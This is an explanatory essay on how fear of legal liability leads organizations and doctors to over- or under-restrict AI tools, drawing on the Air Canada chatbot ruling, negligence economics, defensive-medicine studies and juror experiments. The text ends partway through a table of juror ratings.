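# How Fear of Liability Makes Organizations Restrict AI Too Much or Too Little

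## What liability law charges an organization for when it uses AI

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When a bank, a hospital or an airline uses an artificial intelligence system and the output hurts someone, the injured person can seek compensation from several parties, and the organization that chose to use the system is usually the easiest to find. The amount it expects to pay influences whether it bans AI tools, uses them with checks or uses them without any. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over how the threat of a lawsuit changes the way people drive cars, run restaurants and moor barges.

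Most cases involve four parties. The developer builds or supplies the AI system. The deployer uses it in its own work or offers it to customers. An employee of the deployer often types the request and decides what to do with the answer. The injured person may be a customer, a patient or someone who never dealt with either company.

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy page, one click away, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt brought a small claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own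 actions. He found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline never disclosed what kind of chatbot it ran. A small-claims ruling binds no other court, but the reasoning was ordinary and other courts could easily follow it.

### How a deployer comes to pay

Moffatt won a negligence claim. Negligence law makes a party pay only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that its conduct fell below the standard of care the court requires, and that this caused the loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling Moffatt a service. Claims over bodily injury or property damage don't require a sale. According to an article in Lawfare, a company in the US owes reasonable care to everyone its activities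 foreseeably put at risk.

The carelessness an organization is sued for can be mundane. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) analyzed 51 court decisions on injuries from AI and other software. In one case they describe, patients accused an Atlanta hospital of harming them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

English law looks much the same. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that sets out how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Burges Salmon, a law firm that took part, the taskforce expects courts to hold a careless user of AI liable for foreseeable harm. It thinks the maker of a general-purpose model is mostly safe from claims over uses the maker could not foresee, so the deployer is the likelier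 defendant. The taskforce also raised the possibility, relevant to organizations that ban AI, that a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

Under vicarious liability, an employer also answers for its staff. If an employee carelessly copies a wrong AI answer into a client's advice, the employer pays even if it did nothing wrong itself. In the taskforce's view, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. But an organization can still be liable for an AI system's errors in other ways. Rivers held Air Canada liable without this doctrine because he treated the chatbot as part of the company's own website. Some organizations also owe duties that they cannot hand to anyone else. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) relays the taskforce's example of a public hospital trust that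 buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid paying the patient by blaming the developer, though it can then try to recover some of the money.

Product liability falls mainly on developers, but claims over software are hard to win, which gives injured people another reason to sue the deployer. In the United States, product liability became strict in the mid-twentieth century, so the maker of a defective product paid for the harm however careful it had been. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports that the doctrine has since moved back toward negligence for design defects and missing warnings, and that in a design case the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. That is hard to do when outsiders cannot inspect how a system works. Mello and Guha also found US courts reluctant to treat software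 as a product. In English law, strict product liability covers tangible goods, so it applies to a robot but probably not to a chatbot, though the Law Commission plans to review the point.

Contract differs because the parties choose the terms. A deployer may promise its customers a certain quality of service, and may receive promises from its developer. Burges Salmon reports that contract will generally be the main way of dividing losses within the supply chain. Someone outside the contract can still sue in negligence. Air Canada tried a contractual defense against Moffatt, but it failed because the airline did not produce the contract.

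Regulators can also fine a deployer, even if no one has been injured. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*, a deployer that breaks its duties for high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, risks a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes amendments that took effect in the summer of 2026 and delay the high-risk duties for many systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products.

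Colorado has both delayed and narrowed its rules. Its 2024 act would have placed a broad duty of reasonable care on deployers of high-risk systems, but the state repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it starts on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. It drops the duty of care and leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. People can still sue under the state's existing discrimination law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that in those suits the new act divides fault between developer and deployer in proportion to how much each was to blame.

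### A yardstick for too much and too little

The usual measure of whether a ban is excessive or a rollout careless comes from the economics of accident law. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, subtracted accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents from the benefits people get from their activities. This total includes gains and losses to the deployer, its customers and strangers. An organization over-restricts AI when it bans or limits a use whose benefits to everyone exceed its harms when used with care. It under-restricts when it uses AI with fewer checks than the harms to everyone justify. Careful use means running the tool with every check that costs less than the harm it prevents.

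*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* treats adding up gains and losses across different people as ethically controversial. It proposes instead comparing one person's burden or loss with another's, starting with whoever bears the most. The objection has some force for AI, since a tool may spare many customers a small error while badly hurting a few whom a human clerk would have served correctly. The total is still useful because one can compare it directly with the organization's own gain or loss, which is what the organization acts on.

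### The barge and the taxi

The best-known formula in American negligence law comes from a case about a sunken barge. On January 4, 1944, the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a New York pier after men from a tug had readjusted its mooring lines. Wind and tide carried it against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but it sank because nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and later made up a story to explain his absence.

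In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered whether the owner of a barge that broke away and sank should bear part of the loss. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L, so courts require a precaution when it is less burdensome than the expected harm it prevents. Hand did not assign numbers to these variables. He also limited the duty, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and requiring an attendant only during the working hours of daylight. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

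Economists now apply the formula step by step, requiring each further precaution that lowers expected harm by more than it costs. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the modern one. For a deployer, B, the cost of care, might be the wages of the people who read an AI system's output before it reaches a customer.

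The formula governs how carefully someone does an activity, but not how much of it they do. Shavell built his article around that distinction. Let x be the care an injurer takes, y the amount of the activity, and l(x) the expected accident loss per unit of activity, which falls as care rises. If a(x, y) is the activity's value to the injurer after subtracting the burden of taking care, its total value to everyone is a(x, y) − y·l(x).

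Under strict liability, a driver who may hit pedestrians pays for every accident, so the driver's payoff matches society's, and the care and mileage that are best for the driver are also best for everyone. Under negligence, a driver who meets the standard of care pays nothing, so expected accident losses, y·l(x), drop out of the driver's payoff. That driver takes too many trips because pedestrians bear the cost of the accidents that happen despite careful driving. Businesses have the same problem through prices: careful taxi firms that owe nothing for the remaining accidents charge too little, and people ride too much. Shavell showed that courts could partly offset this by requiring more care than would otherwise be worth its cost, which makes the activity more expensive.

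His result depends on the strong assumptions that courts judge care without error, the legal system costs nothing to run, nobody minds risk itself, and the victim can do nothing to prevent the accident. He proved that when victims can also reduce the danger, no liability rule that depends on care and harm gets everyone's behavior right, because that would require the injurer and the victim each to bear the whole loss. Customers who could check a chatbot's answer elsewhere are partly in the position of such victims, although Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have had to check.

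### What the deployer's own sums look like

In this example with invented figures, a deployer uses an AI tool to handle customers' requests. For every 1,000 requests, the tool saves the deployer $20,000 and prevents human errors that would have cost customers $50,000. It also causes $30,000 of new harm, or $10,000 if staff review its output. The review costs $8,000.

For everyone together, a ban yields 0 because nothing changes. Unreviewed use yields 20 + 50 − 30 = 40, and reviewed use yields 20 + 50 − 10 − 8 = 52. Hand's formula also favors review, which costs 8 and prevents 20 of expected harm. The deployer's own totals can be very different.

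| | Ban | Unreviewed use | Reviewed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0 | 40 | 52 |
| Deployer pays 5% of the AI's harm | 0 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| Deployer pays all of the AI's harm | 0 | −10 | 2 |
| Deployer expects to pay double the AI's harm | 0 | −40 | −8 |
| Deployer pays for the AI's harm only if it skips review | 0 | −10 | 12 |
| Deployer pays in full for both AI and human errors | 0 | 40 | 52 |

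A deployer might pay for only 5% of the AI's harm because few customers notice the errors or sue, or because it lacks the money to meet a large judgment. Review then costs it 8 and saves it 1 in damages, so it skips the review. If it pays for all of the harm, it chooses review but gains only 2, so a legal bill of 3 would lead it to ban the tool. It might instead expect to pay twice the harm because lawsuits bring legal fees and bad publicity on top of damages, or because it cannot predict what a court will accept as careful. Then it bans the tool, and everyone together misses out on a benefit of 52.

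With the same figures, a deployer that pays for a share s of the AI's harm gains 20 − 30s from unreviewed use and 12 − 10s from reviewed use. Reviewed use becomes the better choice once s passes 40%, and a ban becomes better than either once s passes 120%.

The fifth row is a negligence rule that courts apply without mistakes. It gives the deployer a much stronger incentive to review, but it has the flaw that Shavell identified. Suppose a second batch of 1,000 cases is so simple that staff hardly ever get them wrong. The tool prevents no human errors and saves the deployer only 15, while the cost of review and the remaining harm stay the same. Using the tool with review now causes a net loss of 3 to everyone combined, but the deployer gains 7 and so uses it anyway.

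In Shavell's model, strict liability produces the best outcome for everyone because the injurer, or customers who pay the injurer, enjoy all the benefits of the activity. The margin of 2 arises because the largest benefit in this example, the 50 in prevented errors, goes to customers. The deployer gains from it only if customers notice the improvement and pay more for it, or if the deployer already has to pay for its employees' errors. In the second case, the tool cuts the deployer's own bill by 50, and its payoffs match those for everyone combined. Liability for failing to use AI, which the UK taskforce thinks possible for professionals, would push in the same direction because a deployer that banned the tool could owe damages.

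Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues for equal treatment of this kind. He argues that a job candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor or a badly designed algorithm, and that penalties aimed only at AI deter companies from using tools that could reduce such bias. The example supports him on bans, since a deployer that pays the same share of the harm from human and AI errors never does better by banning this tool. But equal treatment does not ensure that the deployer will choose review. If it pays 5% of the harm from either kind of error, it gains 21 from unreviewed use and 14 from reviewed use, and review becomes the better choice only when the common share passes the same 40%.

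## What research on defensive medicine shows about fear of lawsuits

In the example of the 1,000 customer requests, the deployer knows its costs and compares them calmly, but people who fear a lawsuit may be less calm. Economists have spent decades measuring how that fear changes what doctors do, and their results are a rough guide to how it might change what organizations do with AI.

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. The idea dates from the United States of the 1970s, according to a 2022 review, *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*. Defensive medicine takes two forms. In assurance behavior, a doctor adds services of little or no medical value, hoping to prevent a bad outcome, discourage the patient from suing or have evidence to show a court. An emergency doctor who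 orders a brain scan for an ordinary headache may be doing this. In avoidance behavior, a doctor avoids the patients and treatments that tend to end in lawsuits, for instance by giving up trauma surgery.

Many doctors say they practice defensive medicine, both by providing extra care and by avoiding risky procedures or patients. In May 2003, David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many claims, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine, and 824 (65%) responded. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* reports the results, which were published in 2005. Of the respondents, 93% said they practiced defensive medicine, and 92% reported assurance behavior such as ordering tests or referring patients to colleagues. Among those who described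 their most recent defensive act, 43% had used imaging that the patient did not need. In the previous three years, 42% of respondents had restricted their practice by dropping procedures prone to complications or by avoiding patients who had complex problems or seemed likely to sue.

The survey covered the doctors most exposed to lawsuits, at a time when the malpractice insurance market was in turmoil. Those who lacked confidence in their own insurance reported more defensive practice. The survey also provides little information about how many of a doctor's decisions fear had changed.

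### Why insured doctors still fear lawsuits

US doctors have little financial reason to fear malpractice lawsuits. Nearly all of them carry malpractice insurance, and claims seldom exceed what the policy covers. Insurers mostly set premiums by specialty and area, so a doctor's own claims hardly affect the price.

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, point out that malpractice insurance doesn't cover the time a case takes, the distress it causes, or the damage to the doctor's reputation. Anyone who pays to settle a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals, other health professionals and, in some cases, plaintiffs' lawyers can search.

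Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021) report in *How Do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* that about 75% of doctors face an allegation at some point, and that the average doctor spends 11% of a career with a claim open. Each claim takes 2.7 to 5 days of working time, and claims in their Florida data took more than two years on average to close. An allegation is also weak evidence of how careful the doctor was, since fewer than 2% of patients harmed by negligence ever pursue a claim and about 40% of claims end without payment. If doctors fear the claim itself more than the payout, laws that only reduce payouts should reassure them less than laws that make lawsuits rarer.

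### When states changed the law

Many US states have limited malpractice liability, often by capping damages for pain and suffering. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, used these changes to look for defensive care in spending records. They studied elderly patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, all insured by the federal Medicare program. Reforms that directly reduced liability pressure lowered medical spending by 5 to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. If patients did no worse without the extra spending, most of it was probably waste.

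Later work has weakened the result. Carroll and colleagues recount that Kessler and McClellan lowered their own estimate to 4 to 7% in 2002. Two other economists later found reductions of 2 to 5% in Medicare spending, and several teams, along with the Congressional Budget Office, found evidence against any effect. There is less evidence on avoidance. In a study published alongside the Pennsylvania survey, Kessler and other colleagues found that direct reforms raised the number of practicing doctors in a state by 3.3% within three years, Newswise reports. Some of that increase may have come from doctors putting off retirement.

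In childbirth, however, Currie and MacLeod found that less liability led to more procedures. They used a 10% sample of US birth certificates from 1989 to 2001, in the states that changed their liability laws, to compare two reforms that can have opposite effects on doctors' liability. Caps on damages for pain and suffering lower what a doctor could lose from an error. Reform of joint and several liability, the "deep pockets" rule, can raise it. Under the old rule, a patient could collect the full damages from any one of the parties at fault, so a hospital might pay for a doctor's mistake. The reforms they counted allowed this only against a defendant who bore at least half the blame, which left doctors more liable for their own errors.

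Their model explains why the two should differ. Let α be the probability that the doctor makes an error, H the liability the doctor expects if an error happens, and B the benefit from treating the patient, including the fee and minus the effort of being careful. The doctor's payoff is B − αH, and for each patient the doctor chooses to operate or wait, whichever has the higher payoff. A higher H lowers the payoff of the riskier course more, so more liability reduces the use of a procedure only if errors are more likely with it than without it. In marginal cases, where the medical need for surgery is unclear, a Caesarean section may well be the riskier choice. It also earned the doctor roughly twice the fee of a normal delivery.

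Caps on damages raised the rate of Caesarean sections by about 5%, and reform of the deep-pockets rule lowered it by about 7%. Complications that careful doctors can often prevent, such as excessive bleeding, rose by 6% under caps and fell by 13% under deep-pockets reform. Complications that no doctor can prevent, such as a breech position, did not change, and neither did babies' scores on the standard health check at birth. Doctors were therefore performing many of the operations because they paid well and saved time, not as a defense against lawsuits, and fear of lawsuits had kept the number down.

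The finding on caps is the less certain of the two. States often passed several reforms together, and the estimate for caps on pain-and-suffering damages depends on analyzing all the reforms at once. The effect of the deep-pockets reform on complications appears whether the reforms are analyzed together or separately.

### Soldiers who could not sue

All these studies compare higher levels of liability with lower ones. To measure the total effect of fear of lawsuits, researchers need to compare similar patients, only some of whom can sue. Such patients are very hard to find in civilian medicine, but Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found them in the US Military Health System, which spends about $50 billion a year on care for service members and their families.

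According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), active-duty patients whom military doctors treated on a base could sue neither the doctor nor the government. The bar goes back to *Feres v. United States* (1950), in which the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the government over injuries arising from their service. Family members and retirees could sue over care in the same base hospital, and any patient could sue over care at a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

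| | Base hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patient | Could not sue | Could sue |
| Family member or retiree | Could sue | Could sue |

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber used data on about 2.45 million hospital admissions from 2003 to 2013. Military and civilian hospitals differ in more than patients' right to sue, so they measured the difference in care between soldiers on base and soldiers off base, then subtracted the same difference among patients who could sue in both places. In one version of the calculation, in the online appendix, active-duty patients in civilian hospitals received care about 3.5% more resource-intensive than other patients of similar age, health and diagnosis. In base hospitals, their care was about 1.4% less intensive than that of the other patients. The gap between those two figures, roughly 5%, is the estimated effect of immunity.

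Soldiers who go to civilian hospitals might be sicker in ways that the records miss. Hospital closures help address this problem because they moved patients for reasons unrelated to their health. Fifteen base hospitals closed during those years, most of them in a national reorganization of military bases. Among people who had lived within 40 miles of a base hospital, a closure cut the chance of inpatient care at any military hospital by 23%. At the same time as patients moved to civilian hospitals, care for active-duty patients in the affected areas became 3 to 4% more intensive relative to care for their neighbors who had always been able to sue.

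Some closures left patients with another base hospital nearby. Walter Reed, the Army hospital in Washington, for example, merged with one seven miles away. Frakes and Gruber therefore based their main estimates on the distance from each patient's home to the nearest remaining base hospital. The result held when they left out any single closure and when they included only urgent conditions, which they identified by how often patients arrive on weekends.

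By either method, immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%, so the defensive care was mostly diagnostic. There was no evidence in death rates, unplanned readmissions or safety incidents that patients who could not sue fared worse.

Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive", and it has limits. Fewer than one patient in 200 died within 90 days, so a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. Service members are healthier than the general population. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, so they gain less from an extra test than doctors who charge for each one. *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023), a later paper on childbirth in the same system, found that care off base was slightly more intensive and outcomes were notably better. It compares military with civilian care as a whole, so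 it does not isolate the effect of the right to sue, but it is a reason not to assume that all extra spending is waste.

### After an accusation

In the largest recent study, Carroll and colleagues (revised 2024) linked every malpractice complaint against Florida's emergency doctors to records of all the patients those doctors saw. They compared accused doctors with similar doctors who had not been accused, over a four-year window around the complaint. Because complaints arrive on average five quarters after the injury, and often without warning, their timing is close to random.

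Accused doctors saw 9% fewer patients and spent 5% more on each one, ordering more laboratory tests and scans. They were also more likely than their colleagues to leave the hospital where the alleged negligence had happened and move to a similar one. These changes did not look like learning from a mistake. Doctors accused by a pregnant patient became more cautious with all their patients, and dropped complaints had the same effect as complaints that ended in payment. Doctors with several accusations reacted no more strongly than doctors with one. The extra care included services that other researchers rate as low-value, although Carroll and colleagues could not judge the value of all of it.

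Studdert, Spittal and colleagues found in *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* that doctors with several claims were more likely to stop practicing or move to smaller practices, but no more likely to relocate. Those with five or more claims had more than twice the odds of going into solo practice.

Extra spending may protect doctors from malpractice claims. Anupam Jena, one of the three economists behind the Florida study, had earlier found with other colleagues that higher-spending doctors faced fewer claims in six of seven specialties. Among internists, the fifth who spent least, about $19,000 per hospital stay, had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident in the following year, according to Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* For the fifth who spent most, about $39,000, the chance was 0.3%. The spending figures don't show why some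 doctors spent more.

A 2023 study, *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, reports that emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in places and years with higher rates of malpractice claims. Admission and claims rates both fell between 2008 and 2017, so other changes in emergency care may explain some of the association.

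### Why surveys and spending data disagree

In the survey, 93% of specialists reported practicing defensive medicine, yet complete immunity from lawsuits saves the military only about 5%. Michelle Mello and other researchers estimated in 2010 that defensive medicine cost the United States $45.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars. *Defensive medicine through the lens of the managerial perspective* breaks this into $38.8 billion for hospitals and $6.8 billion for physicians. The whole liability system cost $55.6 billion, which *Does Defensive Medicine Change the Behaviors of Vascular Surgeons?* puts at 2.4% of health spending, so defensive medicine alone came to about 2%. Other estimates run as high as $300 billion, but MIT News quotes Gruber as saying that defensive medicine "is not explaining a large share of what's driving U.S. health care costs."

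Most of the gap comes from what each method counts. A doctor who ordered one needless scan last year can truthfully answer yes to the survey. A 2019 clinical review, also titled *Defensive Medicine*, cites an estimate that 2.9% of inpatient costs were purely defensive and another 10.1% partly so. The second figure is more informative, since most orders have several motives. A scan may reassure the patient, bring in a fee, rule out something rare and help the doctor defend against a lawsuit, and a doctor who resents lawyers may remember only the legal motive.

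Spending totals also hide some of the reaction, because the two forms of defensive medicine partly offset each other. An accused doctor in Florida who sees 9% fewer patients and spends 5% more on each bills about 4% less overall, so the total alone would suggest that the accusation had made the doctor thriftier. Colleagues treat the patients the doctor no longer sees, and Carroll et al. estimate the net effect of all allegations at about 1% of emergency department spending.

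Doctors' fear of lawsuits does not follow the law closely. Emily Carrier and colleagues matched doctors' answers to five questions about malpractice worries with nearly 30,000 Medicare claims for patients who had come in with chest pain, headache or lower back pain, according to I.M. Matters' *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (2013). Headache patients were more likely to get a CT or MRI scan if their doctor worried a lot about lawsuits. But that worry had no consistent relationship with objective measures of risk in the doctor's state, such as whether it capped damages, Insurance Journal (2013) reports. Studies of state reforms would therefore miss a fear that doctors everywhere share. The military study does not have this weakness, and its estimate is still only about 5%, so the surveys probably do exaggerate how much fear changes care.

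### How far the comparison with AI reaches

The biggest difference between defensive medicine and AI bans is financial. A doctor who charges for each service loses nothing by ordering a needless scan and may earn from it, while an insurer or the patient pays. Frakes (2015) presented evidence that defensive medicine is sensitive to financial incentives. A company that bans an AI tool saves the cost of the tool and its checks but gives up the gains. In the example with 1,000 requests, the ban costs the deployer $12,000 in savings after review costs, even if it would never owe any damages. This loss discourages excessive bans in a way that has no equivalent for excessive scans. The deterrent is weak, though, because the company doesn't bear the additional $40,000 that customers lose.

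A ban is more like avoidance, which also costs the doctor income. The medical evidence on avoidance is less comforting. In Pennsylvania, 42% of the specialists had restricted their practice, and the accused Florida doctors gave up 9% of their patients. The military study's 5% figure has almost no bearing on bans, because Frakes and Gruber measured how intensively hospitals treated the patients they admitted, and such data leave out patients whom doctors turn away.

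Assurance behavior also has counterparts, such as a second human review that catches nothing. Most companies would pay for that review themselves, so they have a reason to stop. A law firm that bills by the hour is like the doctor with the scanner, because the client pays for the extra checking.

Obstetrics is the closest medical parallel to careless AI use. A company saves more by using AI without review than with it, much as a Caesarean section pays more than a normal delivery, and in both cases liability discourages the more profitable choice. Military doctors showed no measurable decline in care when nobody could sue them, but most had no comparable way to profit from cutting corners. A company with immunity could profit by skipping review, so the childbirth results better predict what it would do.

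Currie and MacLeod's condition also applies here. In their model, doctors are liable for errors whether or not they operate. Suppose a deployer likewise pays a share s of the harm from both human errors and the tool's errors. Reviewed use is then worth 12 + 40s thousand dollars more to the deployer than a ban, so more liability makes the tool more attractive, because it causes less harm than the staff it replaces. If the deployer pays only for the tool's errors, more liability makes a ban more attractive.

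In the studies, accused doctors changed how they treated all their patients, regardless of how much the case cost. By analogy, a company might respond to one lawsuit over a chatbot by restricting unrelated tools. The people who make a company's decisions also feel anxious about lawsuits. A compliance officer who approves a tool that ends up in court may suffer for it, while few people will ever blame her for banning a tool that would have saved money. The medical studies follow individual doctors, so they cannot show how strong this motive is inside companies. If it resembles a doctor's, capping damages for AI errors without making lawsuits rarer would change few decisions.

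## How malpractice risk shapes doctors' use of AI

A doctor who uses an AI tool and is then sued is held to the same standard as any other doctor, which is whether the patient got the care the profession expects. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyzes the legal consequences when a tool's advice differs from the profession's usual practice.

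In their example, a woman has ovarian cancer, and the standard treatment is 15 milligrams of the drug bevacizumab per kilogram of body weight every three weeks. An AI tool recommends 75 milligrams instead. If the doctor gives the standard dose and the patient gets worse, the doctor has met the standard of care and has a strong defense, even if the tool was right. If the doctor follows the tool and the larger dose injures the patient, the doctor loses that defense.

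Doctors are therefore legally safest when the tool recommends what they would have done anyway. Price and his co-authors, all law professors, concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm their decisions, so patients don't benefit when the tool would have done better than the doctor. They didn't expect this to last. According to MedTech Dive, they thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care.

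### A model of the dosage decision

Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, modeled the dosage case mathematically. A doctor estimates the probability α that the standard treatment is right for a patient. She then decides whether to run an AI tool, which recommends the standard or the nonstandard treatment and is right with probability ρ. If she runs it, she then follows or overrides its recommendation. If she picks the wrong treatment, the patient suffers harm and may sue.

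A sensible doctor updates her estimate that the standard treatment is right when the tool recommends a nonstandard one. If her initial estimate is α and the tool is right with probability ρ, her new estimate is α(1 − ρ) / [α(1 − ρ) + (1 − α)ρ]. With α at 60% and ρ at 75%, it drops to 33%.

Dai and Singh compared the present liability rule, which keeps the standard of care as it was before AI, with an alternative that makes the AI's advice the standard.

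| AI recommends | Doctor prescribes | Liable for harm under the present rule? | Liable if the AI's advice is the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes | No |

Even under the present rule, the tool's output matters as evidence. A lawsuit is easier against a doctor who overrode a standard recommendation and harder against one who can show that the tool supported her. The doctor in the model cares about the patient's health and, with weight θ, about her own income and expected liability.

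### Two doctors with the same tool

This example applies Dai and Singh's formulas to invented numbers. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 more to the patient than the wrong one, the tool is right 75% of the time, and using it costs the patient 5, perhaps in privacy or higher premiums. The tool is worth using if it raises the chance of the right treatment by more than 5 percentage points. It does so when the doctor's own best guess would be right less than 70% of the time, which means α is between 30% and 70%. In general, the limits on α are 1 − ρ + c/(u + h) and ρ − c/(u + h), where ρ is the tool's accuracy, c the cost to the patient, u the benefit of the right treatment and h the harm from the wrong one.

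Now suppose a doctor fears lawsuits, earns nothing extra from the tool or the larger dose, and gives her own losses the same weight as the patient's. If a nonstandard dose harms the patient, she expects to lose 200, or 160 if the tool recommended it. For a patient with α at 60%, giving the standard dose without the tool is right 60% of the time and carries no liability. If she runs the tool and follows it, the chance of the right treatment rises to 75%, which is worth 10 to the patient after the tool's cost. But there is a 15% chance (60% × 25%) that the standard dose was right and the tool recommended the other one. Her expected liability is 15% of 160, or 24, which exceeds the patient's gain of 10, so she doesn't run the tool.

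She also doesn't run the tool for any patient with α between 50% and 70%, though it would have helped all of them. But she runs it for patients with α between about 12% and 30%, where her own judgment is good enough. She leans toward the larger dose for these patients, and the tool gives her either some legal protection or a reason to choose the safe dose instead.

Financial incentives produce a different kind of overuse. Suppose another doctor collects a fee of 7 each time she uses the tool and earns 80 more from the nonstandard dose, as can happen when insurers pay more for administering larger doses. She expects to lose 50 if that dose does harm, and the tool's recommendation raises or lowers this loss by 40. She runs the tool when α is below 10% or at least 40%. In the easiest cases, where α is near zero, she is nearly certain that the larger dose is right and will prescribe it whatever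 the tool recommends. She still gains 2 from the fee after counting the patient's cost of 5. Using the tool also adds 20α to her expected liability, because it may contradict her in a case that ends badly, but this is less than the 2 she gains when α is below 10%.

For patients with α between 30% and 40%, the doctor avoids a tool that would have helped them. If the tool gave a standard recommendation, she would either lose the 80 or face a stronger lawsuit, so she prefers not to have that recommendation on record.

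If the tool becomes right 95% of the time, a contradiction becomes stronger evidence against her, and the added liability rises to 36α. She then stops using it for the fee once α passes 5.6% and starts again only at 9%. The doctor therefore no longer uses the tool for a patient at 7%, as she would have with the cruder version. Dai and Singh offer this as a warning against expecting accuracy alone to spread the use of AI. But that patient loses nothing, because the doctor would have ignored the output anyway, and saves the cost of 5. In this example she also uses the better tool for every patient it would help, including those between 30% and 40% whom she used to leave out. Dai and Singh accept that this kind of avoidance may be better for patients.

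Fee-driven overuse probably matters little outside medicine, because few companies collect a fee each time an employee consults an AI system. Within medicine, the model's best policy for insurers is to pay for the tool only when the doctor follows its recommendation, which gives doctors less reason to run it and ignore the recommendation. Avoiding AI out of fear of liability carries over more easily to other organizations. The doctor avoids the tool because she has a legally safe option that doesn't involve it, and for many companies banning AI is such an option.

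### When the AI's advice becomes the standard

When the AI's advice is the standard, the frightened doctor can follow it without fear of liability. She now runs the tool for patients with α between 50% and 70%, who benefit. She also runs it for slightly more of the easy cases, down to an α of 10%. When α is 15%, she is 85% sure that the larger dose is right, but she follows a tool that is right 75% of the time because overriding it could make her liable.

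When a doctor profits from the nonstandard dose, her use of the tool depends on how heavily courts penalize overriding it. If the penalty is small, she runs the tool more often, partly to collect the fee while ignoring the output. A large penalty stops that, but it also makes her avoid the tool for some patients who need it, because it may give advice she does not want to follow. Dai and Singh conclude that neither rule is better for all patients.

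The analysis uses no data on real doctors, and its result depends on courts behaving as in the table. The frightened doctor's avoidance makes sense only if the standard dose protects her from liability.

### Would jurors punish a doctor for following the AI?

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, presented the cancer case to people eligible for American juries. They recruited a nationally representative sample in March 2020 and kept 1,356 people after exclusions, mainly for failing comprehension checks. Each person read one of four stories, in which a tool recommended a standard dose of 900 milligrams or a nonstandard one of 4,500, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score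 means less risk of liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
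|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

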